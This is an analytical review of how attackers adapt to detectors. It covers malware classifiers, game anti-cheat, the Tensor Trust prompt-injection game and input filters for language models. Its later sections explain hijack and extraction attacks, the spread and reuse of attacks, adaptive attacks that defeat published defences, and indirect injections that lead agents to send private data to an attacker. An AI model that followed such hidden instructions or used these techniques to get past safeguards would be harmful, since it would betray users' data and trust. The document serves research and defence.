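
In the test that produced the table, the full system also flagged about a quarter of normal events. Luo reports a lower false positive rate, 3.84%, alongside the 93%, but that rate comes from calibration on new machines.

On public data from a simulated attack on a network of Windows computers, the language model caught between 22.7% and 87.0% of the attackers' events, depending on the machine. It did worst when the attackers behaved most like ordinary users. Luo acknowledges that an attacker who imitated both normal timing and normal commands might escape. The 93% is therefore a result for one attacker, and the design does not show that the model would do at least as well against others.

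The experiments are more useful as evidence that a detector can shape the attacks that survive it. Every variant of the attacker survived in all 12 trials against ordinary rule-based defences, so none had an advantage. When Luo added patrols that killed programs with regular timing and sweeps that deleted suspicious files, all nine variants died. Luo then allowed longer pauses and let some variants keep their files in an ordinary folder. One of the next eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs undetected by patrols. Its advantages were in timing and file location, which the defences checked. Luo describes this as blind selection, but Luo chose the eight variants and lifted the limit on pauses because the previous round had shown that the limit mattered.

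### What it takes to keep up

Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy, but someone has to label the new files. Kan and colleagues tried active learning, in which staff label only the files with the least certain predictions and add them to the training data each month. They also tried rejection, in which the classifier sets doubtful files aside for staff to inspect. The table shows the results for DREBIN over four years. The third column uses an estimate, cited in both versions of *TESSERACT*, that an average company can label 80 files a day.

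| Method | Files for staff to examine | Days of work | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| Label 1% of files | 1,993 | 25 | 0.632 |
| Label 10% | 20,127 | 252 | 0.705 |
| Label 25% | 50,355 | 629 | 0.763 |
| Label all | 201,490 | 2,519 | 0.794 |
| Reject doubtful files, no retraining | 29,391 | 367 | 0.537 |

Labelling 1% of the files brought nearly half the improvement that came from labelling all of them, and labelling them all would have taken almost seven years of work for a four-year test. Going from 10% to 25% takes another 377 days of work and adds less than 0.06 to the AUT. The experiment assumed that correct labels were ready every month. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so a real company would probably recover less of the lost accuracy. If staff check only the files with uncertain classifications, they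 will miss malware that the classifier rates as harmless with high confidence. Checking a random sample of the remaining files would catch some of it, just as checking a random sample of approved card payments would catch some fraud.

A company can save work by retraining its classifier only when the data seem to have changed. Many methods detect change from a rising error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that this requires immediate labels, which malware analysts rarely have. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) instead grouped similar files and retrained when the groups became less distinct. Accuracy was generally within 1% of that from regular retraining, with much less retraining.

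Rejection works only if the classifier assigns low confidence to the files it gets wrong. In the 2018 study, rejecting 10,283 files raised DREBIN's AUT over two years from 0.58 to 0.72, but rejecting 3,595 files lowered MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.28. More elaborate methods do not always produce better confidence scores. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, in some tests, DeepDrebin with a simple confidence score matched or beat two methods designed to cope with drift.

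## Anti-cheat: a year of published figures from Battlefield 6

Electronic Arts (EA) has published figures for its online shooter Battlefield 6 that come closer to showing how attackers respond to a particular update, which the malware archives can't show for antivirus software. Since the game came out in October 2025, EA has reported how many matches cheaters affect, and has sometimes given the dates when it switched on new detections and when cheat makers got round them.

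### What anti-cheat software observes

The most common cheats in shooter games are wallhacks, which show a player opponents behind walls, and aimbots, which aim the gun. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines how 11 popular shooter games defend against such cheats, which read or alter the game's memory while it runs.

That memory is on the player's own computer, and the player is the attacker. Unlike people with a virus, who want the antivirus program to find it, people who install a cheat want the anti-cheat program to fail. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that they will help the attack succeed.

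Anti-cheat makers have one advantage because Windows normally lets only approved software run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They can get Microsoft's approval, while cheats have to do without it. From the kernel, an anti-cheat program can inspect every other program on the computer. The strongest anti-cheat programs start when the computer does and keep checking the kernel for changes, while weaker ones run as ordinary programs and scan for suspicious software. Collins and colleagues still found cheats on sale for all 11 games.

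The game's server can't detect which programs a player is running, but it records where each player aimed, when they fired and whom they killed. Cheaters can't edit that record, and a cheat is of little use unless it changes what happens in the match. However, very good players also produce unusual records. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) lists trusted hardware as another kind of defence, alongside programs on the player's machine and detection on the server.

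EA's anti-cheat system, Javelin, runs in the kernel and also uses data from the server. On a PC, the game requires Secure Boot, which lets only approved software start the computer, and TPM 2.0, a standard for a security chip that other programs can use to check the computer's state.

### The match infection rate

EA's main measure is the match infection rate, the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. In a November 2025 post titled *Battlefield 6*, EA_Leeuw explained that EA prefers this measure to the number of bans because a ban may come only after the cheater has spoiled many matches.

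A match counts as infected if it included a player whom EA has confirmed as a cheater or suspects of cheating. According to EA_Rtas, EA bans every confirmed cheater in *Battlefield 6*. It can suspect players on evidence too weak for a ban, such as reports from other players or footage on social media.

A low infection rate means that cheaters are very rare, because one is enough to infect a match. If every match had 64 players and a share *c* of all players cheated, with cheaters spread at random, the rate would be

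$$1 - (1 - c)^{64}$$

A rate of 5% would then mean that about one player in 1,250 was cheating. But real cheaters are not spread at random. Someone who plays all day before being caught affects many more matches than someone EA bans after the first match.

The table shows how the rate changed. Most of the figures come from EA's monthly posts, the first of which was *Battlefield 6* (2026). The figures for July to September come from three reports by Kicevski (2026) on what EA had posted on the games store Steam: *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74% Before Ending at 4.76%*, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* and *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*. EA often revises a figure later, so the rate given for the end of one month may not match the rate given for the start of the next.

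| Month | Start | During the month | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | About 2% in the week after launch | |
| November | | 2.58% on the 28th | |
| December | 2.53% | Low of 2.03% | 3.09% |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | Gradual rise | 3.60% |
| February | 3.72% | 5.01% on the 15th, 2.30% on the 25th | |
| March | 2.53% | 3.27% on the 30th | |
| April | 2.39% | 4.95% on the 19th | 4.68% |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on the 11th, 3.14% on the 19th | 5.09% |
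| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on the 11th, 5.88% on the 24th | 6.59% |
| July (new method) | 4.62% | 5.74% from the 13th to the 15th | 4.76% |
| August (new method) | 4.64% | 2.89% on the 25th | 3.24% |
| September (new method) | 3.51% | 3.64% on the 2nd, 3.27% on the 10th | 3.41% |

### Two sharp falls

The rate first fell sharply in February, from a peak of 5.01% on the 15th to a low of 2.30% ten days later. According to EA, new detections and faster bans began to take effect on the 15th. The rate then rose again as cheat makers responded, and reached nearly 5% on 19 April, about eight weeks after the low.

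The second fall was almost as large, but the rate rose again much sooner. EA had held back new detections and other features for the start of the game's third season, and switched them all on when ranked play began on 12 May. Over eight days the rate fell from 5.61% to 3.14%. EA then saw most cheat makers switch to faking compliance with TPM 2.0, which got them past some of the new features. By the end of May, 12 days after the low, the rate was back up to 5.09%, reversing about four fifths of the fall. EA later revised the figure for the start of June to 5.52%, which would mean that nearly all of the fall had been reversed, unless the low of 3.14% also needs revising upwards.

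This is some of the most direct evidence of adversarial drift in the fields covered so far. EA knew when it had released its new defences, and it saw cheat makers adopt a technique aimed at one of its checks. EA also says it infiltrates private cheating communities, so it doesn't have to rely on the infection rate alone to learn what they are doing. But ranked play gave people a new reason to cheat from the same day, so some of the rise after 19 May may have come from extra cheaters rather than weaker detection. The infection rate cannot separate the two.

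EA already knew about the fake TPM compliance. It had allowed exceptions to the requirement because some motherboard makers had not implemented the feature properly, which caused trouble for honest players. Ending the exceptions would affect about 1.24% of active accounts, most of which EA believed were cheating or otherwise breaking the rules. EA first worked with manufacturers and showed warnings to affected players. In its report on June, EA acknowledged that the warning period had let the infection rate climb. EA began enforcing the requirement without the exceptions at the end of August, more than three months after the cheat makers' switch.

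The rate had already fallen to 2.89% before enforcement began, so enforcement can't have caused that fall. The rate didn't drop noticeably afterwards either. It stayed between 3.27% and 3.64% throughout September, and EA credited other new detections with helping to keep it stable. EA had expected enforcement to help, and the rate might have risen without it, but the published figures don't show a clear benefit.

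### Why the rate depends on the detector

The infection rate depends on whom EA suspects as well as on who is cheating. Let *T* be the true share of matches with a cheater. Let *r* be the share of those matches in which EA confirms or suspects the cheater, and *f* the share of clean matches in which it wrongly suspects someone. The published rate is then

$$M = rT + f(1 - T)$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how the published rate can change while the amount of cheating stays the same.

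| What happens | True rate *T* | Cheaters found *r* | False suspicion *f* | Published rate *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| EA gets better at finding cheaters | 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Cheaters switch to a cheat nobody notices | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Players report more honest opponents | 5% | 60% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

EA got better at finding cheaters in January, when the published cheating rate rose from 2.38% to 3.60%. EA_Rtas attributed the rise partly to six newly detected "stealth" cheats, whose users avoid standing out and so attract few reports. If those cheats were already in use in December, some of the apparent increase in cheating came from better detection, though EA did not say how much.

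Nobody can observe the third situation directly. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reported that players had asked how EA could know its success rate when the most successful cheaters go undetected. EA answered that it also counts suspects, but that count leaves out anyone whom neither EA nor another player suspects. The rise in late May therefore depended on EA still suspecting many of the cheaters who had got past the new features. If EA had suspected none of them, the rate would have stayed low.

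Over the summer, EA noticed that the rate was rising steadily without any matching change in the cheating groups and tools it follows. It traced the rise to reports against honest players, especially skilled ones who spent most of their time in vehicles. Some helicopter pilots regularly made more than 100 kills in a match, and one account had reported nearly everyone it ever played with.

In August, EA changed its method to exclude players who have been reported for a long time but have never shown any other sign of cheating and have repeatedly passed manual review. EA counts them again as soon as another sign appears. The change lowered the end-of-June figure from 6.59% to 4.62%, a drop of 30%.

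More than half of the fall from 6.59% in June to 2.89% in August came from the change in method. Under the new method, the rate fell from 4.62% at the end of June to 2.89%, or by about half from its mid-July peak of 5.74%. That is still a substantial improvement, but the February and May peaks were measured with the old method and are not comparable with the later figures.

The new method probably gives a better estimate, but it also makes the rate depend more on EA's other detections. A cheater whom only other players suspected used to stay in the count, but can now drop out after enough time and enough manual reviews. EA argues that cheaters don't last that long because it bans most of them within their first few matches or hours, but it can only know this about the cheaters it catches.

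EA also recalculates past months as its signals improve, even when its method stays the same. Within a month, the figure for 31 December fell by about a quarter, from 3.09% to 2.28%. The figure for the start of April fell from 2.97% to 2.39%, while the one for the start of June rose from 5.09% to 5.52%. Changes of a few tenths of a point from month to month may therefore mean little. The falls in February and May, at around 2.5 points each, were much larger than any of these revisions.

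EA's other monthly figures are harder to interpret. Javelin blocked 580,389 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game in December and 168,568 in April. The drop could mean that fewer people tried to cheat or that more of them succeeded, and the infection rate did roughly double during April. EA also counts how many of the cheat programs and sellers it tracks have reported problems, such as features that stopped working. That share was 96.3% in November 2025 and 95.5% in the report on June, while the infection rate EA reported rose from about 2% to 6.59%. A cheat can evidently have problems during a month and still spoil many matches.

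### Holding back detections and delaying bans

EA does not always ban players as soon as a new detection catches them. A cheat maker whose customers lose their accounts right after an update can probably tell what gave them away. If EA bans everyone it has caught in a single wave weeks later, the cheat maker has to work out which of many possible causes was responsible. EA says it does this with its most valuable detections so that cheat makers can't easily get round them.

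Suppose EA can develop one new detection every 60 days. If it bans cheaters immediately, the cheat maker needs five days to find and fix the problem, so players get five days without that cheat. If EA waits 20 days and then bans all the cheaters at once, the fix might take 15 days. Players then get 15 days out of 60 without the cheat, but only after 20 days of cheating that EA could have stopped.

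Delay helps in this example because the cheat maker then takes longer to recover. If the cheat maker could still fix the cheat in five days, EA would gain nothing by waiting. If EA could produce new detections faster, waiting would waste time when it could be using them.

EA acknowledges that ban waves let cheaters affect more matches, and now combines them with immediate bans. An account flagged by a hidden detection waits for the next wave unless it reaches certain combinations of volume, player reports or game statistics, in which case EA bans it at once. This has reduced the average time to a ban. A ban that follows many reports probably also reveals less about the detection, since the cheat maker can't easily tell whether the reports or the hidden detection caused it.

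EA also holds back detections and releases them in sets, for a similar purpose. Cheat makers then have to deal with several changes together, and EA can time the release for when it expects the most cheating. EA described a seasonal cycle in which it uses up its store of new detections around the start of a season and then rebuilds it.

In April, the infection rate roughly doubled while EA was mostly saving detections for the next season, although it released a few as the rate approached 5%. Part of that rise, and part of the fall after 12 May, therefore came from when EA chose to use detections it had already built. Comparing only the rates on 11 May and 19 May would overstate how much EA's detection improved between those dates.

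### The price of a cheat

The Battlefield 6 figures all come from EA, the game's publisher. The prices cheaters pay for cheats give an outside measure of how well a game's anti-cheat works, because they don't depend on the publisher finding the cheaters.

Collins and colleagues collected prices from 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites worked much like ordinary online shops, with subscriptions that cost from $10 to $240 a month. From the sites' traffic and the share of visitors who typically buy something from an online shop, they estimated that between 30,000 and 174,000 people bought cheats each month, for total sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Both ends of the range equal about $35 per buyer per month.

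The researchers also tested the anti-cheat programs of the 11 games and compared the results with detailed prices from 21 of the sites. Cheats for games with stronger defences cost more and spent more time out of action. Price had no such relationship with a game's age or popularity. The Debrief (2024) reported that Valorant and Fortnite had the strongest defences in the study, and Counter-Strike 2 and Battlefield 1 the weakest. *Watching the Watchers* (2025), a later Black Hat talk by the same research group, reported prices from $12 to $220 a month.

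Cheat prices also provide some of the information that the game-theoretic models lacked. Hardt and colleagues had to guess what it would cost a spammer to change a review, whereas anyone can look up the price of a cheat. But that price includes the seller's profit as well as the work of getting past the defence, and it doesn't show how many people cheat. Eleven games are also a small sample, and the tests covered only the anti-cheat software on the player's computer. A game whose software is weak might still catch many cheaters on its server.

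A record of prices over time would be more useful for measuring adaptation. If the price of Battlefield 6 cheats had jumped after 12 May and fallen back once cheat makers faked the TPM check, that would have been independent evidence for EA's account. The 2024 study compared games with one another and came out before Battlefield 6.

### XGuardian: a detector that watches how players aim

Detection on the server leaves less for the cheater to tamper with, and researchers can test it on recorded matches. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the direction each player is looking. For each kill, it uses about a second and a half of aiming data to calculate the aim's speed, its acceleration and how sharply it turned. A neural network checks each kill for signs of cheating, and a second model combines the results into a verdict on the player for that match.

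The researchers tested it on 2,903 Counter-Strike 2 matches from the gaming platform 5EPlay. Staff had checked by hand which players were cheating. The researchers divided the matches into three parts and tried all six ways of using one part for training, one for adjustment and one for testing. In the best of the six tests, they reported 90.7% recall and a 4.1% false positive rate. The averages across all six were 88.4% and 5.9%.

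Taken at face value, XGuardian's best result implies that in a group of 1,000 players that includes 20 cheaters, it would flag about 18 cheaters and 40 honest players. More than two thirds of the people flagged would be innocent. Zhang and colleagues accept that staff have to review every case before a ban.

However, Zhang and colleagues averaged these figures over cheaters and honest players, weighted by the size of each group, so they are not recall and false positive rate in the usual sense. Recall averaged this way equals accuracy, as they note in an appendix. About 94% of the players in the best test were honest, so a model that never flagged anyone would have had higher recall by this measure than XGuardian did. The published false positive rate equals 1 minus the published precision in every test, so it isn't the share of honest players flagged.

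The published averages and the number of players in each group are enough to estimate how many people XGuardian flagged. The table gives these estimates for three of the six tests.

| Test | Published recall | Cheaters flagged | Honest players flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published result | 90.7% | 101 of 108 (94%) | 162 of 1,711 (9.5%) |
| Standard setup for later experiments | 88.9% | 96 of 127 (76%) | 178 of 1,754 (10.1%) |
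| Fewest cheaters caught | 88.2% | 38 of 127 (30%) | 133 of 1,754 (7.6%) |

In the best test, XGuardian caught slightly more cheaters than the headline figure suggests, but flagged more than twice as many honest players. With 20 cheaters among 1,000 players, it would flag about 19 cheaters and 93 honest players. The other two tests have nearly the same published recall, although XGuardian caught 76% of the cheaters in one and only 30% in the other. Zhang and colleagues described the detector as stable because the published figures differed so little.

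The researchers report that 5EPlay's own system had a recall of 47.5% and a false positive rate of 10.1%. If the platform calculated these figures in the usual way, XGuardian caught far more cheaters in most of the tests while flagging about as many honest players. In that case, it did not cut false alarms by the factor of 1.7 that the researchers claim.

Extra false alarms matter less if reviewers can dismiss them quickly. XGuardian marks the moments in a match that led it to flag a player, and Zhang and colleagues tested this with four experienced reviewers and six recordings. Two of the recordings showed honest players whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged. The reviewers cleared these players in seven of eight decisions, and the one mistake came from a reviewer working without XGuardian's explanations.

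The researchers also divided the matches at random instead of by date. As in the malware studies that used random splits, the test may have included cheats the model had trained on. The results don't show how XGuardian would do against cheats that came out later.

Zhang and colleagues tested XGuardian against evasion using 22 cheaters from the recorded matches who already played somewhat like honest people. For each of them, at least one of XGuardian's aiming measurements was within 10% of the average for honest players. XGuardian caught 18 of the 22, or 82%. The researchers treated this as a small drop from 88.9% that could be due to chance, but 88.9% is the accuracy for all players, including honest ones. By the calculation above, XGuardian caught about 76% of all the cheaters in that test, so it did no worse against these 22.

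That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well XGuardian detects cheaters who adapt to it. These cheaters had never faced XGuardian, and each was close to the honest players' average on at most one measurement, so it could still detect them from the other measurements. With only 22 cases, the true recall for such players could also be anywhere from about 61% to 93%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adapting would not help cheaters much, because anyone who copied honest play perfectly would lose the advantage of cheating. Dalvi and colleagues made a similar assumption about spammers. But a cheater may be content with a small advantage. The six stealth cheats that EA began to detect in January had found users even though they were designed not to have a large effect on a match.

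## Tensor Trust: an online game in which every attack and repair was recorded

EA's infection rate misses cheaters nobody suspects. Tensor Trust, an online game, doesn't have this problem because it checked whether every attack succeeded and recorded the result. A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released the game in 2023.

In the game, a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The player chooses a secret access code and writes instructions, which usually tell the model to reply "access granted" to the code and reject anything else. Attackers can't see the code or the instructions. They enter text meant to make the model disregard its instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A hijack makes the model grant access directly, and an extraction makes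 it reveal the code, which the attacker then enters. A successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the victim's balance, while a failed attack earns the defender a small reward. Players can see the full text of every attack on their account, along with the model's reply and the result.

The defences in Tensor Trust are written instructions, not trained classifiers. They have no score or threshold, and players change them by rewriting a few sentences. But they do the same job as a detector and can make both kinds of error, admitting an attacker or refusing the right code. The game accepts a defence only if the model grants access when given the right code, so a player can't simply block everything. Owners can see at once which attacks got through and read them in full, so there is no label delay. The record therefore shows how repeated play goes when defenders have unusually good information.

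### Waves of attacks

Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2023) announced the game in *Tensor Trust: An online game to uncover prompt injection vulnerabilities*. They complained that chatbot makers could fix weaknesses only as fast as users found and shared them, and hoped that a competitive game would speed this up.

Toyer and colleagues used a statistical method to sort 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies, and tracked the most common ones over nine weeks. At first most players asked directly for what they wanted. Later many switched to one role-play scenario, and then to a rare word that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the game's only model at the time, handled badly.

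The researchers attribute these waves to the attack history. Players read the attacks that beat them, use those attacks on others and repair their own accounts, so a strategy spreads until most active accounts can resist it. The waves fit this explanation, but a strategy would also fade if players switched to a better one while the old one still worked. The sample left out hijacks that players had tried on only one account, which may make sharing look more common than it was.

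### Repairs after a breach

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied what individual players did after an attack, using all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. The attacks on other players succeeded 7.9% of the time.

Many breached accounts had been more or less abandoned. The owner returned within a week after only 27% of breaches. Of those breaches, 78% were followed by a changed defence within the week, and 32% within an hour. Some of these players would have edited their defences anyway. Owners changed their defence within a day of 17% of all breaches, which Chen and colleagues estimate is only 3.3 percentage points more often than after a failed attack on the same player. The true effect of a breach may be larger,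 because failed attacks often come shortly before successful ones.

To test whether the repairs worked, the researchers grouped nearly identical attack texts into families. In 218 cases, attacks from the family that had caused the breach arrived both before and after the repair. Their success rate against that player fell from 54% to 24%, so the defence's recall on that family rose from 46% to 76%. Over the same periods, their success rate against other players only fell from 30% to 28%, which shows that the attacks had not stopped working in general.

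Subtracting the small fall elsewhere leaves a drop of 28 points. The researchers' main estimate, which gives more weight to the cases with the most precise data, is 24.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3 to 36.2. The size of the drop depends on how closely the later attacks resembled the one that caused the breach:

| Later attacks counted | Drop in success, relative to other defenders |
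|---|---|
| Same text only | 47.4 points |
| Very similar texts | 37.8 points |
| Similar texts (main estimate) | 24.5 points |
| Loosely similar texts | 16.5 points |

Each row uses a somewhat different set of cases, but the pattern suggests that players repaired their defences mostly against the wording they had seen. A player who tested a new defence only on the attack that had beaten the old one would probably overestimate it. Lowd and Meek's test of retrained spam filters raised the same doubt.

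The repairs may also have achieved less than these figures suggest, because owners chose when to change their defences, perhaps after an unusually bad run, and attackers chose whether to come back. Five attack families account for 45% of the weight in the main estimate.

### Reusing the attacks that worked

Chen and colleagues then asked whether players who received an attack went on to use it against others. Active players both receive and send more attacks, so comparing players with each other would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared texts for the same player at the same moment. For each attack text that a player received for the first time, they drew up to five other texts that other players had sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same model and a similar balance. The player had never used these texts and didn't receive them in the next two weeks.

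When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for the matched texts. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because players could read the attacks they received but could not read the matched texts anywhere in the game. The 0.03% mainly reflects how rarely a player found the same text elsewhere or came up with it independently.

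The comparison with failed attacks is more informative because players could read those too, yet reused only 0.7% of them. When the same text beat some players and failed against others, the players it had beaten were 9.8 percentage points more likely to reuse it, so better writing in the successful texts does not fully explain the difference in reuse.

Players were also good at telling real success from apparent success. In some failed attacks, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game counted it as a refusal. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study thought most of these replies granted access, but players reused only 1.0% of these near-misses unchanged. They used edited versions of near-misses about as often as edited versions of successful attacks, so they may have learned from the technique without copying the text.

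Being attacked successfully mainly changed which texts players used in their own attacks, and did not make them more likely to attack. Reuse of received texts was concentrated among players who were already attacking heavily, and only 6 of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received.

The researchers also traced the texts behind 300,092 attacks, leaving out very short ones and those that contained the access code:

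| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received it earlier | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had received a similar text earlier | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Others had used it earlier, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Texts that attackers had received earlier succeeded four times as often as texts they were the first to use, probably because players reused the ones that worked. The table shows only the order of events, so some players may have learned a text from a friend or a website after it had appeared in their history. But nearly half of the successful hijacks used texts that were new to the game when the attacker first tried them.

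### One repair, many copies

A player who repairs a defence protects one account, but anyone with a working attack can try it on all the others. Within a week, owners changed their defence after 21% of all breaches and used the same family of attacks on someone else after 12%, and some did both. A third of the players who reused a text that had been used against them included their attacker among the targets, and the rest used it only on third parties. The longest chain of reuse passed through seven players.

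A rough calculation shows how this could produce the waves that Toyer and colleagues saw. Suppose the same attack breaches 100 players' accounts, and 12 of those players each try it on 40 other accounts. If it works 30% of the time, those 480 attempts cause 144 new breaches, and the attack spreads. Once repaired defences bring the success rate down to 20%, 100 breaches lead to only 96 more, and the wave starts to shrink. The numbers of accounts are invented, but the 12% of players who reuse the attack and the 30% success rate come from the study.

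This imbalance exists because every player has a separate defence. When Google updates Gmail's spam filter, the update can protect every inbox at once, but a spammer who gets past the filter can also reach all of those inboxes. Companies that build products on language models are in some ways closer to the players of Tensor Trust, because each writes its own instructions and has to repair them itself.

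Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agents read. The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, an attack that beats a strong defence probably threatens many weaker ones.

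### Play money and old models

Tensor Trust's players were volunteers competing for virtual money, and the rules rewarded them for attacking. Unlike fraudsters, they did not risk losing an account or a stolen card when an attempt failed, so they could try as often as they liked. Defenders also had an easier job than most, because each defence only had to accept one access code, while a repaired spam filter has to keep accepting millions of different legitimate messages.

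Perhaps the biggest difference is that the victims in the game were often attackers themselves, whereas people who receive spam rarely send it. The 10.0% reuse rate is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary victims would copy an attack. It is more relevant to places where attackers see one another's methods, such as the markets for evasion tools and game cheats.

The game's models were also weak by current standards. In tests that Toyer and colleagues built from the game's attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18% of hijacks and GPT-4 resisted 84%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure is low partly because the tests included only attacks that had fooled at least two of three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini resisted 76% or 86% of Tensor Trust attacks, depending on where the defence was placed in the prompt.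 Extra training raised these figures to 91% and 94%.

But these are static tests on attacks that people wrote for older models. In a separate test where people could adapt their attacks, GPT-5-Mini resisted 63.8% of them before the extra training and 88.2% after it. The tests used different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap between their results. Some of the benchmark's access codes also do not meet the conditions stated in their own defences, according to *Semantic Overlays* (2026), so a model can lose marks for following its instructions correctly.

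### Publishing attack records

The attack history helped players repair their defences, but it also gave them working attacks to use on others. Anyone who publishes records of successful attacks faces the same trade-off.

Toyer and colleagues released almost the whole record, as they had told players they would. Other researchers can use it to train detectors and to check companies' claims about their models. OpenAI's researchers were still using it for tests more than two years later. Toyer and colleagues also named commercial products on which some of the attacks had worked, after telling the companies. They argued that real attackers could find newer and more useful attacks on dedicated websites.

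Dziemian and colleagues were much more cautious with attacks on current models. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models whose weights anyone can download. Government institutes in Britain and the United States received the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen but not against any closed commercial model. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, describes the general approaches that worked but leaves out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request.

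Chen and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for security tools. A tool could explain which technique defeated which instruction, but withhold the full text until the owner has changed the defence. In the first two weeks, 81% of the reuse of successful attacks happened within a day, so a short delay might prevent much of the reuse or only postpone it.

Withholding the attack text could also slow repairs. When owners returned within a week of a breach, 42% of the time they tested the same family of attacks on their own defence, which is hard to do from a description. A tool could instead run the test and show the owner only the result. But a description can still teach an attacker the technique, and the players who edited near-misses seem to have needed little more than that.

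Delaying publication of an attack makes most sense when one organisation can fix the weakness for everyone before the attack becomes public. If thousands of companies each have to repair their own instructions, some will still be vulnerable whenever the attack is published, and the companies have no way to test their repairs while it stays secret.

All Tensor Trust players could read their attack histories, so the data can't show how much they would have repaired their defences or reused attacks without that access. Chen and colleagues propose randomly assigning victims to see an attack's full text, a summary, or the text after a delay, then measuring how well they repair their defences and how often they reuse the attack.

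## Input filters on language models: fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Tensor Trust players defended their accounts with written instructions alone. Companies that offer language models to the public often add an input filter, a separate classifier that can block a prompt before the model answers it. Some also run an output filter, which checks the model's answer.

These filters guard against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants forbidden help. In an indirect prompt injection, which Dziemian and colleagues studied, the user is innocent and the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The model may then forward the user's private mail to the attacker. Refusing to answer is usually the right response to a jailbreak. After an injection, the system should ignore the hidden instructions and still do what the user asked, as *Defending against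 Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### What a fixed list measures

Developers usually test a defence on a published list of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of those attacks that work. This rate measures the whole system rather than the filter alone, because the model may refuse an attack that the filter misses.

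Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that fixed tests include attacks because they worked on some earlier model. Developers may have trained a new filter on the same attacks or similar ones before testing it. A low attack success rate then shows only that the filter blocks old attacks, which is still useful because many people keep sending them.

Researchers who worked on image classifiers had already seen defences fail against attackers who adapt. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly anyone who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it with attacks designed to beat it, while a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got past all thirteen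 of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, although nearly all the designers had run such tests, and found that most of the defences added no protection.

A common mistake in testing defences was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Designers testing their own work may also stop looking for weaknesses too soon. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

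### The size of the gap

He and colleagues compared static and adaptive tests of seven published defences for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and online banking. They recorded the success rate of the best attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, these rates averaged 21.7% in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

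Adaptation probably does not explain the whole gap between the static and adaptive results. The static tests used 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the researchers tested them on only 40 cases, chosen from those they describe as vulnerable. Any attack should do better on vulnerable cases. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much of the gap came from the choice of cases. The success rate for adaptive attacks could also be too low, since a more skilled attacker might have found better ones.

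He and colleagues also built a defence that trains the model to check each action against the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. But they tested it themselves, as the designers of the image defences had tested theirs.

### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its model Gemini. Each test starts with an invented conversation that contains private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses one of its tools to send the information to the attacker.

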